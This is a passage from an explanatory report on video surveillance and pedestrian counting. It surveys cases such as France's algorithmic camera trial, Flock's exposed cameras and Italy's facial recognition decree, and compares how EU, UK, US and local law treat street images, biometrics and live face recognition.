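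A case outside the trial shows that police may use a forbidden function if their software includes it. In December 2024 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered the interior ministry and six municipalities to correct failings in their use of BriefCam, a program for analysing recorded video. Police didn't normally use its face recognition function, but the CNIL learned of one investigation in which they had.

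### A temporary law, extended

The CNIL had told the public that the Olympic systems could not continue after 31 March 2025 without a new law. Parliament first tried to provide one by adding an extension to a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council struck it out in April 2025 as unrelated to the bill, according to a legal submission by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025).

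Legislators then extended the trial to 2027 in a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics. In July 2026 they adopted a public order law known as RIPOST, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August (RTL, 2026). Article 50 of the law extends the trial to 2030 and widens it. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that authorities may now use the software around buildings and public places exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. A permit can last three months instead of a few weeks, and authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

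La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, predicts that surveillance will become almost permanent. The law allows this, but whether it happens depends on how officials use these powers. The group mentions no change to the ban on face recognition and is unlikely to have overlooked one.

The evaluation committee declined to recommend either ending or extending the trial, calling this a political choice. In September 2024, months before the evaluation appeared, Laurent Nuñez told a parliamentary hearing that he strongly favoured renewal. He was then head of the Paris police and a member of the committee's group of users. By 2026 he was the interior minister responsible for the RIPOST law.

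### Flock's open cameras

Flock is best known for its plate readers, but police have also used its cameras to search for pedestrians. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for specific people, such as a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches referred to race or to signs of political affiliation. A town that bought the cameras to read plates may therefore also have a way to search for people by description.

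Another Flock product, the Condor, was designed from the start to follow people, and it can turn, tilt and zoom in on faces automatically. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that anyone online could watch at least 60 of these cameras live, download 30 days of recordings and change their settings without a password.

The technologist Benn Jordan discovered that the camera feeds were open and told Jon Gaines, a security researcher. They found many of the cameras through Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. A 404 Media journalist then stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone. The open feeds also showed children in a playground.

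In Brookhaven, Georgia, a camera zoomed in on a man on rollerblades and followed him along a path. Minutes later he appeared on another open camera further along, and viewers recognized him by eye, without matching software. The picture was sharp enough to show what he was watching on his phone. Jordan said he had also identified specific people in the footage with publicly available investigation tools.

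The investigators showed what a stranger could do, but not how many strangers had done it. The OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) nevertheless classed the event as an incident, because the exposure itself had harmed people's privacy. San Diego's council leaders had raised their concerns about Flock's data 12 days before 404 Media published its report. According to Kurrant, at least 30 American cities have cancelled or declined Flock contracts since early 2025, amid scrutiny of federal immigration agencies' access to plate data.

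These cameras put pedestrians at risk without anyone having to decide on a new use for them. If they had processed the video on the device and kept only counts, there would have been no month of video to download.

### Promise, law or hardware

The cases differ most in what stood between the recorded images and another use.

| Case | What was supposed to limit use | What the equipment could do | What happened |
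|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first network | The stated purpose of measuring traffic and pedestrians | Record video | Police used the video, and the city shut the network down |
| San Diego, since 2023 | An ordinance, a contract and a police policy | Record video and read plates | The council renewed police use after public hearings |
| Cadillac Fairview | A promise of anonymity | Turn faces into stored numerical records | Regulators found 5 million records, and the company disabled the system |
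| France | A temporary law and software with restricted output | Record ordinary video and raise alerts | The evaluation found no misuse, and Parliament extended the trial |
| Flock's Condor cameras | Control over who could log in | Follow people and zoom in on faces | At least 60 cameras were open to anyone |

The promise was the weakest protection, partly because outsiders had no way to check it. Shoppers could not see the camera or the database, and journalists and then three regulators had to establish what "anonymous" meant. The French law worked better while it was in force, because it specified what the software could report and who could use it. Legislators could still widen it, but they had to do so in public, and the Constitutional Council once blocked them because they had used the wrong bill.

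In all of these cases, the hardware could record identifiable people. The French alert software came closest to protecting pedestrians, as it had no function for recognising anyone, but it ran on video from cameras that recorded people clearly. If San Diego had counted pedestrians with very coarse infrared sensors, police would have received only blurred heat shapes.

That would also have deprived them of evidence, and the need for evidence is the strongest argument for reuse. When a camera has filmed a murder, few people would want the city to withhold the video because it bought the camera to count pedestrians. A promise never to share footage is hardest to keep in the cases that matter most to the public. Once the police have a procedure for obtaining video after a murder, they can also request it after a robbery. A city that stores no video doesn't face these requests, but it has to accept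 that it won't have footage of some crimes committed in front of its sensors.

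## What does European law allow?

Two EU laws govern most of what a city may do with street images. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any use of information about identifiable people. The AI Act of 2024 restricts particular uses of AI, including recognising people from a distance. Police follow a separate data protection directive when they prevent or investigate crime. National law adds more rules, which have been important in France and Italy.

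### When is a street image personal data?

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an operator must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out from others. How likely a means is to be used depends on factors such as cost, time, the available technology and how that technology is developing.

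The EU's Court of Justice has read this test broadly. In *Breyer* (2016), German government websites had stored visitors' internet addresses, which only the internet providers could connect with names. The court held that the addresses could be personal data for the government if it had a legal way to get the names, for example after a cyberattack. In *Ryneš* (2014), it treated video from a homeowner's camera as personal data because viewers could identify people filmed in the street.

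European law doesn't govern New York's traffic cameras, but they are a useful example of how it would apply. When the view is 20 metres wide, a face in the feed has one pixel between the eyes, so nobody is likely to use face recognition on it. The legal test also covers ways of identifying people other than by face or gait. A neighbour might recognise someone by a yellow coat and the door and hour at which they left, and an operator might zoom in. Dobler and colleagues' claim about resolution therefore addresses only part of what a European regulator would consider. The regulator would probably treat the feed as personal data and the hourly totals from a busy corner as anonymous.

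France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published a draft position on "smart" cameras in January 2022. According to the IAPP, the draft advised operators to consider lowering the definition of their images. The CNIL presented this as a safeguard for operators subject to the GDPR, not as a way to escape it.

The CNIL also reasoned that the risks remain even if a camera deletes its images at once, because the GDPR covers every operation on personal data, including anonymisation. A counter that processes images on the device therefore still handles personal data for a fraction of a second. Its operator needs a stated purpose and a legal basis, must tell passers-by about the camera, and must usually assess the risks in writing first.

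Keeping no video makes compliance much easier, because the operator has no archive to secure and nothing to hand over when a passer-by asks for a copy of their data. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, operators also do not have to collect extra information about people just to answer such requests.

### When does it become biometric data?

The GDPR protects biometric data more strictly than ordinary personal data. It defines biometric data as data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. A photograph doesn't qualify merely because it shows a face. Article 9 bans processing biometric data to identify people uniquely, with exceptions such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

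Suppose two identical cameras each film 10,000 people a day in sharp detail. The first only detects and counts them, and its video is personal data but not biometric data. The second computes an embedding of each face and compares it with a watchlist. It processes the biometric data of all 10,000 people, including those who match no one on the list, even if it deletes their embeddings immediately.

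The rules that apply depend on what the operator does with the image. Most modern cameras are sharp enough for face recognition, so if capability alone were enough, the strictest rules would cover nearly every shop camera and holiday snapshot. As with on-device counters, the weakness is that a software update can add face recognition to a camera without anyone noticing.

The records of a re-identification system are personal data even without names, because their purpose is to single people out. If the system uses faces, gait or build, they are very probably biometric data too. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, treat recognising a returning visitor as unique identification, even if the operator doesn't know the visitor's name. But estimating visitors' age and sex without creating templates of their faces doesn't fall under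 Article 9.

Clothing and bags are harder to classify. They aren't physical characteristics of the person, so a search for red backpacks probably falls outside Article 9. But re-identification networks usually process the whole body, and it is hard to tell how much of a match came from clothing and how much from body shape. An operator that wanted to rely on this distinction would have to test its software on people who had changed clothes.

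### A serial number in someone else's hands

Before sharing data, operators often replace names with codes, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. The Court of Justice ruled on such data in September 2025. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that dealt with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Board invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors, passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers, and kept the key to the codes. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

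The court held that coded data isn't always personal data for everyone. It may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of finding out whom it concerns. The data remained personal for the Board, which had the key. The Board's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depended on whether the data was personal for the Board when it collected the comments, not on whether it was personal for Deloitte.

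If a city's cameras give each passer-by a serial number, and the city sends a university the paths but keeps the embeddings, the city is still handling personal data because it could match a path to a photograph. It must therefore tell passers-by that it shares the paths with the university. The university might be able to argue that the paths are anonymous in its hands, but only if they are short. In phone data, four known places and times were enough to single out about 95% of people, so a long path can identify someone even without the embeddings.

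In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR as part of a package called the digital omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. A city could then argue that its public camera feeds are anonymous in its own hands, even if a viewer with better software or local knowledge could name the people in them. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change, arguing that it goes further than the court did. The change would take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it.

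### France: the right to object and the exception for statistics

The CNIL published its final position in July 2022, after a public consultation. It covers cameras whose software analyses public space in real time without recognising anyone. According to *CNIL's position on "smart" cameras in public spaces*, it excludes biometric systems, analysis of recorded video and scientific research. It would therefore not cover the New York counting study, which was research, but it would cover a city's use of the same program to plan crossings.

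People can object to the use of their data under Article 21 of the GDPR, including when a public body uses it for a public task. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, notes in its summary of the law, *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique*, that the right must be effective "at any time". Smart cameras usually can't respect this right because they record whoever walks into view. To leave out people who had objected, the software would have to recognise them, which would require the kind of gallery they were objecting to. Some companies suggested that people could object by making a gesture or wearing a badge, but the CNIL found this an excessive burden.

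An operator that can't offer a workable way to object therefore needs an official text that removes the right to object and sets safeguards in its place. A local council can now adopt such a text within its own powers, but France's constitution requires an act of parliament when authorities use cameras to detect or prosecute offences. For example, the CNIL says a town may not use its street cameras to spot illegally dumped rubbish without such a law.

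The main exception to the right to object is for statistics. The operator can exclude the right if honouring it would make reliable figures impossible, or if there is no practical way to honour it. To qualify, the system must produce only aggregated, anonymous results, and its purpose must not be to trigger immediate decisions.

Most pedestrian counting is easy to justify under European law. A city that counts people for a year and then widens a pavement is using statistics, as is a metro operator that measures crowding and shows passengers which carriages are emptiest, an example the CNIL gives. A crossing that gives pedestrians a longer green light whenever the software counts ten people waiting is more doubtful, because the count is used to change the signal immediately. The crowd-density alarm in the French Olympic trial also relied on a count, but it alerted staff to a specific place,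 and it needed a special law.

The operator must also show that it needs a camera at all. The CNIL mentions infrared sensors as a less intrusive means to consider first. A city would struggle to justify video for an hourly total on a footpath, but would have a better case if it needed to tell cyclists from pedestrians across a whole junction.

### Enforcement and the Nice ruling

The CNIL issued formal notices in late 2024, a year after the investigative newsroom Disclose revealed that police and municipalities were using the video analysis program BriefCam. The CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (2024) describes inspections of four interior ministry services and eight municipalities. The inspectors found no live analysis of street images by the national police and no live face recognition.

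Investigators, however, had been using such software on recorded video since 2015. French law allows this for criminal investigations if the magistrate in charge authorises it case by case. But the ministry had recognised only in 2023 that this law applied, and it had sent the CNIL some of the required documents years late or not at all. The software's publisher had added face recognition in an update, and somebody had then used it in an investigation, so the CNIL ordered the ministry to remove or restrict the function. An unused function may not count as biometric processing, but a regulator can still require an operator to remove it.

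The municipalities used their software in three ways, and the CNIL treated each differently:

- Detecting apparent offences, such as illegal parking, or "abnormal" events, such as people gathering, was in principle illegal.
- Counting pedestrians, bicycles and lorries was legal if the town informed people properly, which some had not done.
- Searching recorded video was legal in response to a request from judicial investigators, but municipal police could not start such searches on their own initiative.

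Six of the eight municipalities received notices.

The city of Nice connected software to cameras at school entrances to detect cars parked illegally during school hours and alert the municipal police. In May 2025 the CNIL told the city that the law didn't permit this. Nice asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul that opinion, but the court dismissed the appeal. Conseil d'État's *Nice* explains that the internal security code allows video surveillance of public places, but its silence on software that analyses the images systematically and automatically can't be read as permission. No other law authorised the system either.

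The Nice system looked for cars, but the court's reasoning could also raise doubts about pedestrian counters, since they too analyse street images systematically and automatically. The CNIL's exception for statistics is based on data protection law, not on the security code, and the court's summary doesn't mention it. Unlike a pedestrian counter, the Nice system also sent alerts to the police. The exception therefore probably still applies, but a French city that connects counting software to its security cameras takes a greater legal risk than one that installs separate counters and keeps only the numbers.

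### The AI Act's ban on live identification

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They may use it where strictly necessary to:

- search for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
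- locate or identify someone suspected of a listed serious offence, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may search only for specific people. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and get authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency, they can start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the request is refused. A member state must also pass its own law to use the exceptions, and it may choose a narrower version or none.

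These limits are much tighter than those on London's police. Of the 173 arrests in the Croydon pilot, 37 were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, which aren't on the AI Act's list of offences.

The ban covers gait as well as faces. The act defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of physical, physiological, behavioural or psychological features to establish who someone is, by comparing them with stored data. Its recitals list gait, posture and body shape among these features. "Real-time" includes short delays, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

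The ban has gaps. Clothes aren't on the list of features, so a live search for a man in a green parka seems to be allowed. It is unclear whether a system "establishes the identity" of someone if it follows them from camera to camera under a serial number without naming them. The ban also applies only to the police and those acting for them. For a shopping centre that wants to recognise its visitors, the main obstacle is Article 9 of the GDPR. A counter that only detects people isn't a biometric system, so none of these rules apply to it.

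### Searching the video afterwards

The AI Act doesn't ban police from identifying people in recorded video, but it classes the systems that do this as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human supervision. When police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26 requires authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. Police don't need this authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person.

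This difference in treatment is open to criticism, because a search of last week's video can reveal as much about a person as a live search, and more if it covers many cameras. Live identification lets officers act within seconds, including on a mistaken match, whereas recorded searches leave time to check. But recorded searches also let police look back at people nobody suspected when the camera filmed them, the power that troubled the judges in the Baltimore aircraft case.

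The duties for high-risk systems, including the authorisation rule for recorded searches, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Another part of the digital omnibus postpones them to December 2027 at the latest for biometric systems. In July 2026, *AI Act all'italiana* (Padella, 2026) already described the EU's guarantees as weakened by the omnibus.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
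| GDPR, including Article 9 on biometric data | Cities, companies and researchers | Since May 2018 |
| Directive on police data, which allows biometric processing only where strictly necessary | Police and prosecutors, through national law | Since May 2018 |
| Ban on live identification | Police and those acting for them | Since February 2025 |
| Ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping of the web or CCTV | Everyone | Since February 2025 |
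| Duties for high-risk systems, including authorisation of recorded searches | Makers and users of the systems | Originally August 2026, under the omnibus December 2027 at the latest |

Until the rule in the last row applies, someone who objects to a police search of recorded video has to rely mainly on the directive, national law and the courts.

### Italy switches on live face recognition

Until 2026, Italy was one of the stricter countries. Its privacy authority, the Garante, had blocked every attempt to install face recognition in Italian cities, according to Il Post's *Come funzionerebbe il riconoscimento facciale che vuole il governo* (2026). The digital rights group Hermes Center wrote in March 2026 that police could use biometric identification only on recorded video.

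Euronews' *Riconoscimento facciale* (2026) describes Brussels' view of facial recognition as "forbidden in public spaces", which leaves out the exceptions. The Italian government approved a draft decree on 10 June to adapt national law to the AI Act, but opposition objections blocked a vote in parliament on 30 July. The cabinet approved an amended text on 4 August, after the EU's warning and disputes within the governing coalition, Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reports. Legislative Decree 160/2026 took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

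On 30 September, Italian police gained legal permission to use real-time facial recognition. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) described this the next day as a deployment, but police still need an authorisation and a case that fits the decree before each use.

The decree uses all three exceptions. Article 8 allows live identification to prevent a serious and specific threat, or to find missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Another article allows live searches in criminal investigations. Studio Cataldi's *IA* explains that these can target fugitives and people against whom there is sufficient evidence of certain offences. Police may not use databases scraped from the web. According to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), they must build a separate database for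 each purpose and delete it when the authorisation expires.

Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister, defended the decree by saying it leaves nothing automatic to AI. He also said prosecutors and judges would share control over the systems, but did not explain how. Under Article 8, a police chief who wants a preventive search asks the public prosecutor, who decides how, when and for how long. In an emergency, police can tell the prosecutor by phone, start at once and apply within 24 hours. The prosecutor then has another 24 hours to decide.

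The law professor Mitja Gialuz, who gave evidence to parliament on the draft in July, welcomed that police would at last have a legal basis but doubted that prosecutors should authorise searches. As Gialuz (2026) notes, the Court of Justice has ruled that a prosecutor who directs an investigation can't independently approve access to phone records for it. A preventive search is different, so EU law may not strictly require a judge. But the prosecutor would be judging requests from the same police chiefs who supply staff for the prosecutor's own investigations.

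Gialuz also objected that, in criminal cases, police officers who couldn't wait for the prosecutor could switch the system on themselves and scan everyone's face in a square. Italian law doesn't let them start tapping a phone that way, or even obtain one suspect's phone records.

### The seven-day archive

The most heated argument was about Article 10, which covers existing security cameras with added face recognition. Police may turn on face recognition only after a crime. But the draft allowed the system to automatically process the biometric data of everyone who entered a place or event with "public order and safety" needs, and keep it for seven days. In stadiums, the system could link the picture of each seat with the name on the ticket.

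The government argued that collecting the data and recognising people were separate steps, and that recognition would happen only after an offence. The centre-left opposition replied that the collection itself was harmful because it covers people whom nobody suspects. Barbera (2026) reports in *Riconoscimento facciale con l'IA, il governo accelera ma Pd e M5S insorgono* that the opposition saw this as a move towards general surveillance. The Garante gave a favourable opinion but asked for changes. Gialuz considered this article the most problematic in the decree, because the AI Act's recitals warn against indiscriminate surveillance and "places" could mean a permanently monitored station or square.

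The cabinet changed the article before approving it. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists the new safeguards as checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archive, and deletion after seven days. The final version still lets police link pictures of faces to ticket data at some events and keep them for a week, but summaries of it refer to images where the draft referred to biometric data.

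That change matters legally because a system that stores only pictures and computes embeddings after a crime creates no biometric data in a week without a crime. After a crime, though, police would have to compute an embedding of everyone in the archive to find the offender, so a spectator's face could be processed this way because of a crime someone else in the stadium committed.

Such an archive would also make recognition unusually easy because it would store names with faces and, unlike the gallery used in a street search, would almost certainly include the person police are looking for. But spectators who swap seats or use a friend's ticket would be stored under the wrong name, so even a perfect face match would lead police to the wrong person.

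Gialuz proposed limiting these searches to a list of offences, such as those involving violence against people or property, because the draft allowed them for any crime. Gialuz also criticised the draft for not requiring two people to separately confirm a match before police act on it. The AI Act requires this check for high-risk biometric identification systems, but lets national law waive it for the police where it would be disproportionate.

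## What do the laws of the United Kingdom, the United States and China require?

The AI Act's ban on live identification doesn't bind British police, because the United Kingdom left the EU before the EU adopted it. Britain kept a domestic version of the GDPR called the UK GDPR, and the Data Protection Act 2018 contains separate rules for the police. The United States has no national equivalent of either EU law. China has detailed rules on face recognition, with wide exceptions for public security.

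### Why South Wales Police lost in 2020

The case that shaped British policy began in Cardiff. South Wales Police used live facial recognition near Ed Bridges, a local resident, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. Bridges wasn't on a watchlist. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the police on three points:

- The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The intrusion into private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires.
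- The force's written assessment of the privacy risks wrongly assumed that the system complied with Article 8.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, which public bodies must do under their equality duty. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, and the court held that this didn't excuse the police.

The court did not object to the technology itself. It found the two deployments proportionate because the effect on Bridges was negligible and did not grow with the number of other people scanned. On that reasoning, scanning half a million people would be no harder to justify than scanning one.

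### London's rules in the High Court

The Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, whom a camera had confused with his brother, challenged it together with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. In the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the judges ruled for the police on 21 April. They considered only whether the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. It allows live facial recognition in three situations:

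- at crime hotspots and missing-person hotspots;
- to protect major events and critical infrastructure;
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place.

According to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026), police identify crime hotspots by dividing London into a grid of hexagons and scoring each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon qualifies if it ranks in the top quarter for its police area, so even the safest area would contain hotspots.

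The claimants argued that this opened large parts of London to the cameras, especially crowded places. The judges replied that the number of people passing isn't a criterion, and that many busy places don't qualify. The claimants also objected that police could draw on "operational experience" when choosing hotspots. The judges read this as the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, and called it "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of an individual officer. They found that the policy supplied the criteria missing in the Bridges case.

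The claimants didn't argue that the cameras were disproportionate or bring a claim under the equality duty. Page calls the lack of an equality claim a missed opportunity, because of concern that police use the cameras disproportionately in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that police might have used the same watchlist at two different places, but said this concerned how officers applied the policy, which they had not been asked to decide. They found the rules clear enough but did not decide whether the rules allow too much. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

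### Permanent cameras on Oxford Street

The judges also declined to consider whether the policy could cover permanent cameras, calling this speculation. But the Metropolitan Police plan to start using permanent live facial recognition cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, in December 2026, according to the news digest *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026).

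They are part of a larger plan for central London. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reported in June that police would attach dozens of static cameras to street furniture by the end of the year. Emarat Al Youm's *تسوقك تحت المراقبة في أكسفورد .. مئات الكاميرات تمسح الوجوه في لندن* (2026) puts the number at hundreds, which is probably an exaggeration.

Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, expects the cameras to scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. If they scan 300,000 a day with the same error rate as the Croydon pilot, which had one false alert, they will wrongly flag someone about every day and a half. This estimate is rough, but even a very accurate system will make regular mistakes at this scale.

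Cameras described as "permanent" may be fixed in place without running all the time. In Croydon, police switched on the fixed cameras only for particular operations. This matters legally because the Metropolitan Police's safeguards apply to each deployment, so officers have to justify the place, authorise the operation and draw up a new watchlist every time. If the Oxford Street cameras ran every day, those decisions could easily become routine.

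### What the government announced in November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office promised a specific law on police use of facial recognition. The law would require police to act proportionately and on intelligence, and to use the technology only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. A new independent watchdog would oversee the police. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. The government also plans two legal codes, one for the police and one for businesses such as shops.

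Ministers' main reason for consulting on a new framework is that the current law is hard to follow. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office calls the current law a patchwork. It gives the example of a Croydon resident who wants to understand the legal basis for the cameras on their high street. They would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's policy and impact assessments.

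The government also wants new rules because, according to the same consultation paper, the existing framework doesn't give police enough confidence to use the technology "at significantly greater scale". The government is therefore writing the rules partly so that police can scan more people. It has already put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales.

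In a government survey of 3,920 adults, two in three supported police use of facial recognition, though many worried about misuse and mistakes. The consultation drew 1,261 online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and the Home Office didn't treat these as representative.

None of these promises is law yet. The government plans to carry them out through a Police Reform Bill, which it had not put before Parliament by 17 November.

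| Question | In force in December 2026 | Announced, not in force |
|---|---|---|
| What lets police use face recognition? | Common law powers, within human rights, equality and data protection law | An act with specific powers and duties |
| When may they use live cameras? | When their force's policy allows it, within those laws | When it is proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be present |
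| Who checks them? | The courts, the ICO and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | A single watchdog that can seek an injunction |
| Must they test for bias? | Yes, under the general equality duty | Yes, with independent tests for bias by age, gender and race |
| What binds shops? | The UK GDPR | The UK GDPR and a separate code |

The proposed test for live cameras could be weak, depending on how strong the intelligence has to be, because wanted people "could be present" on almost any busy street in London. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, gave one limit, saying that if she had an unpaid parking fine, she "would not expect this technology to be used for that", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

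William Webster, the government's commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, supports the plan but lists gaps in it. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how officials will measure necessity and proportionality, how the code for businesses will be enforced, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry on 25 November into police technology, including live facial recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026).

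### Why civil liberties groups object

Campaigners' main complaint is that facial recognition spread among police and companies before there was a law to govern it. Big Brother Watch makes this objection in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), which welcomes the idea of a law but calls for the Metropolitan Police to stop using the technology until Parliament has legislated. Akiko Hart, the director of the civil liberties group Liberty, told Foot that police should pause their use of the cameras, "not expand it".

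In Scotland, by contrast, ministers intend to establish that police use of facial recognition is lawful before any deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). The English approach has given the public more evidence about how the cameras perform, but it also meant scanning millions of faces before Parliament had debated specific rules.

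Other objections would remain even if a law were passed. In August 2026, eight groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to cancel its planned deployment of facial recognition. According to *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police* (Collings, 2026), the force had called the technology "just another tool", while the groups say it treats everyone who walks past as a suspect. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), Liberty asks for a list of permitted purposes in the law, independent authorisation and a truly independent watchdog. Police would then need permission from outside the force, whereas senior officers in London currently authorise their own force's deployments.

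The *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), from the data protection regulator (ICO), supports responsible police use but insists that data protection law stay central. Data protection law also covers the councils and companies that count pedestrians, which a law on police use wouldn't.

### Gait, clothes and counters in British law

British law already treats gait the same way as faces. The Data Protection Act defines biometric data almost exactly as the GDPR does, and the consultation paper gives the way people walk as an example of such data.

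The paper classes software that finds hats, bags and jackets as "object recognition", which uses no biometric data. Its example is searching hundreds of hours of high-street CCTV to trace the route of a wanted person in a particular jacket. The Home Office asked the public whether the new law should cover such searches. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, answered that the law should cover any tool that identifies, matches, monitors or profiles people, so that police couldn't avoid the rules by changing technology.

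Each of these positions would leave data protection law to govern ordinary pedestrian counters. The planned framework would extend beyond the police to other public bodies, but only for law enforcement and some safeguarding work, according to EconoTimes. It may therefore cover some of a council's uses and not others. Some councils in England already match faces against a police database in real time, and councils have asked for more regulation, according to *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* (Peters, 2026). A council that counts shoppers with the same cameras would need to keep the two systems strictly separate.

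### The United States: a constitution and many local laws

The United States has no general federal law on privacy or on face recognition. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly, but not against city governments. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after its stores wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

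The Fourth Amendment binds cities and police but gives people limited protection on public streets. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that someone driving on public roads can't reasonably expect their movements to stay private. The 2018 *Carpenter* ruling made an exception for phone location records, but the majority said it wasn't questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

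Courts disagree about whether filming one place for a long time is a search. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a federal appeals court in Chicago found that filming a man's home from nearby poles for about 18 months wasn't a search. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled the same year that three months of filming was one. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Boston split evenly on whether eight months of filming was a search. The Baltimore ruling on aerial footage binds only federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

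Under these rulings, a city can almost certainly film a pavement and count the people on it without a warrant. Comparing one passer-by's face with a watchlist is probably not a search either, though none of these cases decided that. The constitutional argument against surveillance is strongest when police link many sightings into a record of someone's life.

### What Illinois, California and Washington protect

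State laws give people more protection against companies, depending on how each law defines biometric data.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. It doesn't mention gait, and it excludes physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. A company must get written consent before it collects the data covered, which would be very hard to get from passers-by. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. A company that scanned the faces of 10,000 people on a pavement without consent could face claims of $10 million or more.

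However, the Illinois law exempts state and local governments and companies working for them. A company hired by a shopping mall to recognise faces on the street outside would need everyone's consent, but not if it did this for the city.

The definition of biometric information in California's Consumer Privacy Act includes "gait patterns or rhythms" that contain identifying information, and images of faces from which software can extract a template. The data must be used, or intended for use, to establish someone's identity, so sharp video from a camera that only counts people probably isn't biometric information. The act applies to for-profit businesses above a certain size but not to public bodies, and it mostly lets people limit the use of their data or have it deleted after it is collected.

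Only one of Washington State's several relevant laws mentions gait. The state's 2017 law on biometric identifiers lists fingerprints, voiceprints and eyes, but excludes data generated from photographs and video, so it doesn't cover most street cameras. The My Health My Data Act of 2023 is much broader, because it treats biometric data as health data and includes identifying gait patterns. Businesses need consent to collect such data unless they need it to provide something the person has asked for, and a passer-by hasn't asked for anything. Government agencies are again exempt.

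A third Washington law, passed in 2020, does bind public agencies, but it covers only faces, not gait or clothing. Police generally need a warrant to identify people live or to track them persistently, except in emergencies. Tracking counts as persistent once an agency keeps a face template for more than 48 hours, even without a name, or links the data to something that makes the person identifiable. Few laws anywhere define re-identification so precisely.

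### City bans and surveillance ordinances

In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Boston, Oakland and others followed. Portland, Oregon, also banned private companies from using it in places open to the public, such as shops. San Francisco's ban covers only recognition based on the face, but Oakland widened its ban in 2021 to include gait and other unchangeable characteristics that software can measure from a distance. Even Oakland's ban seems to allow searches by clothing, since people can change what they wear.

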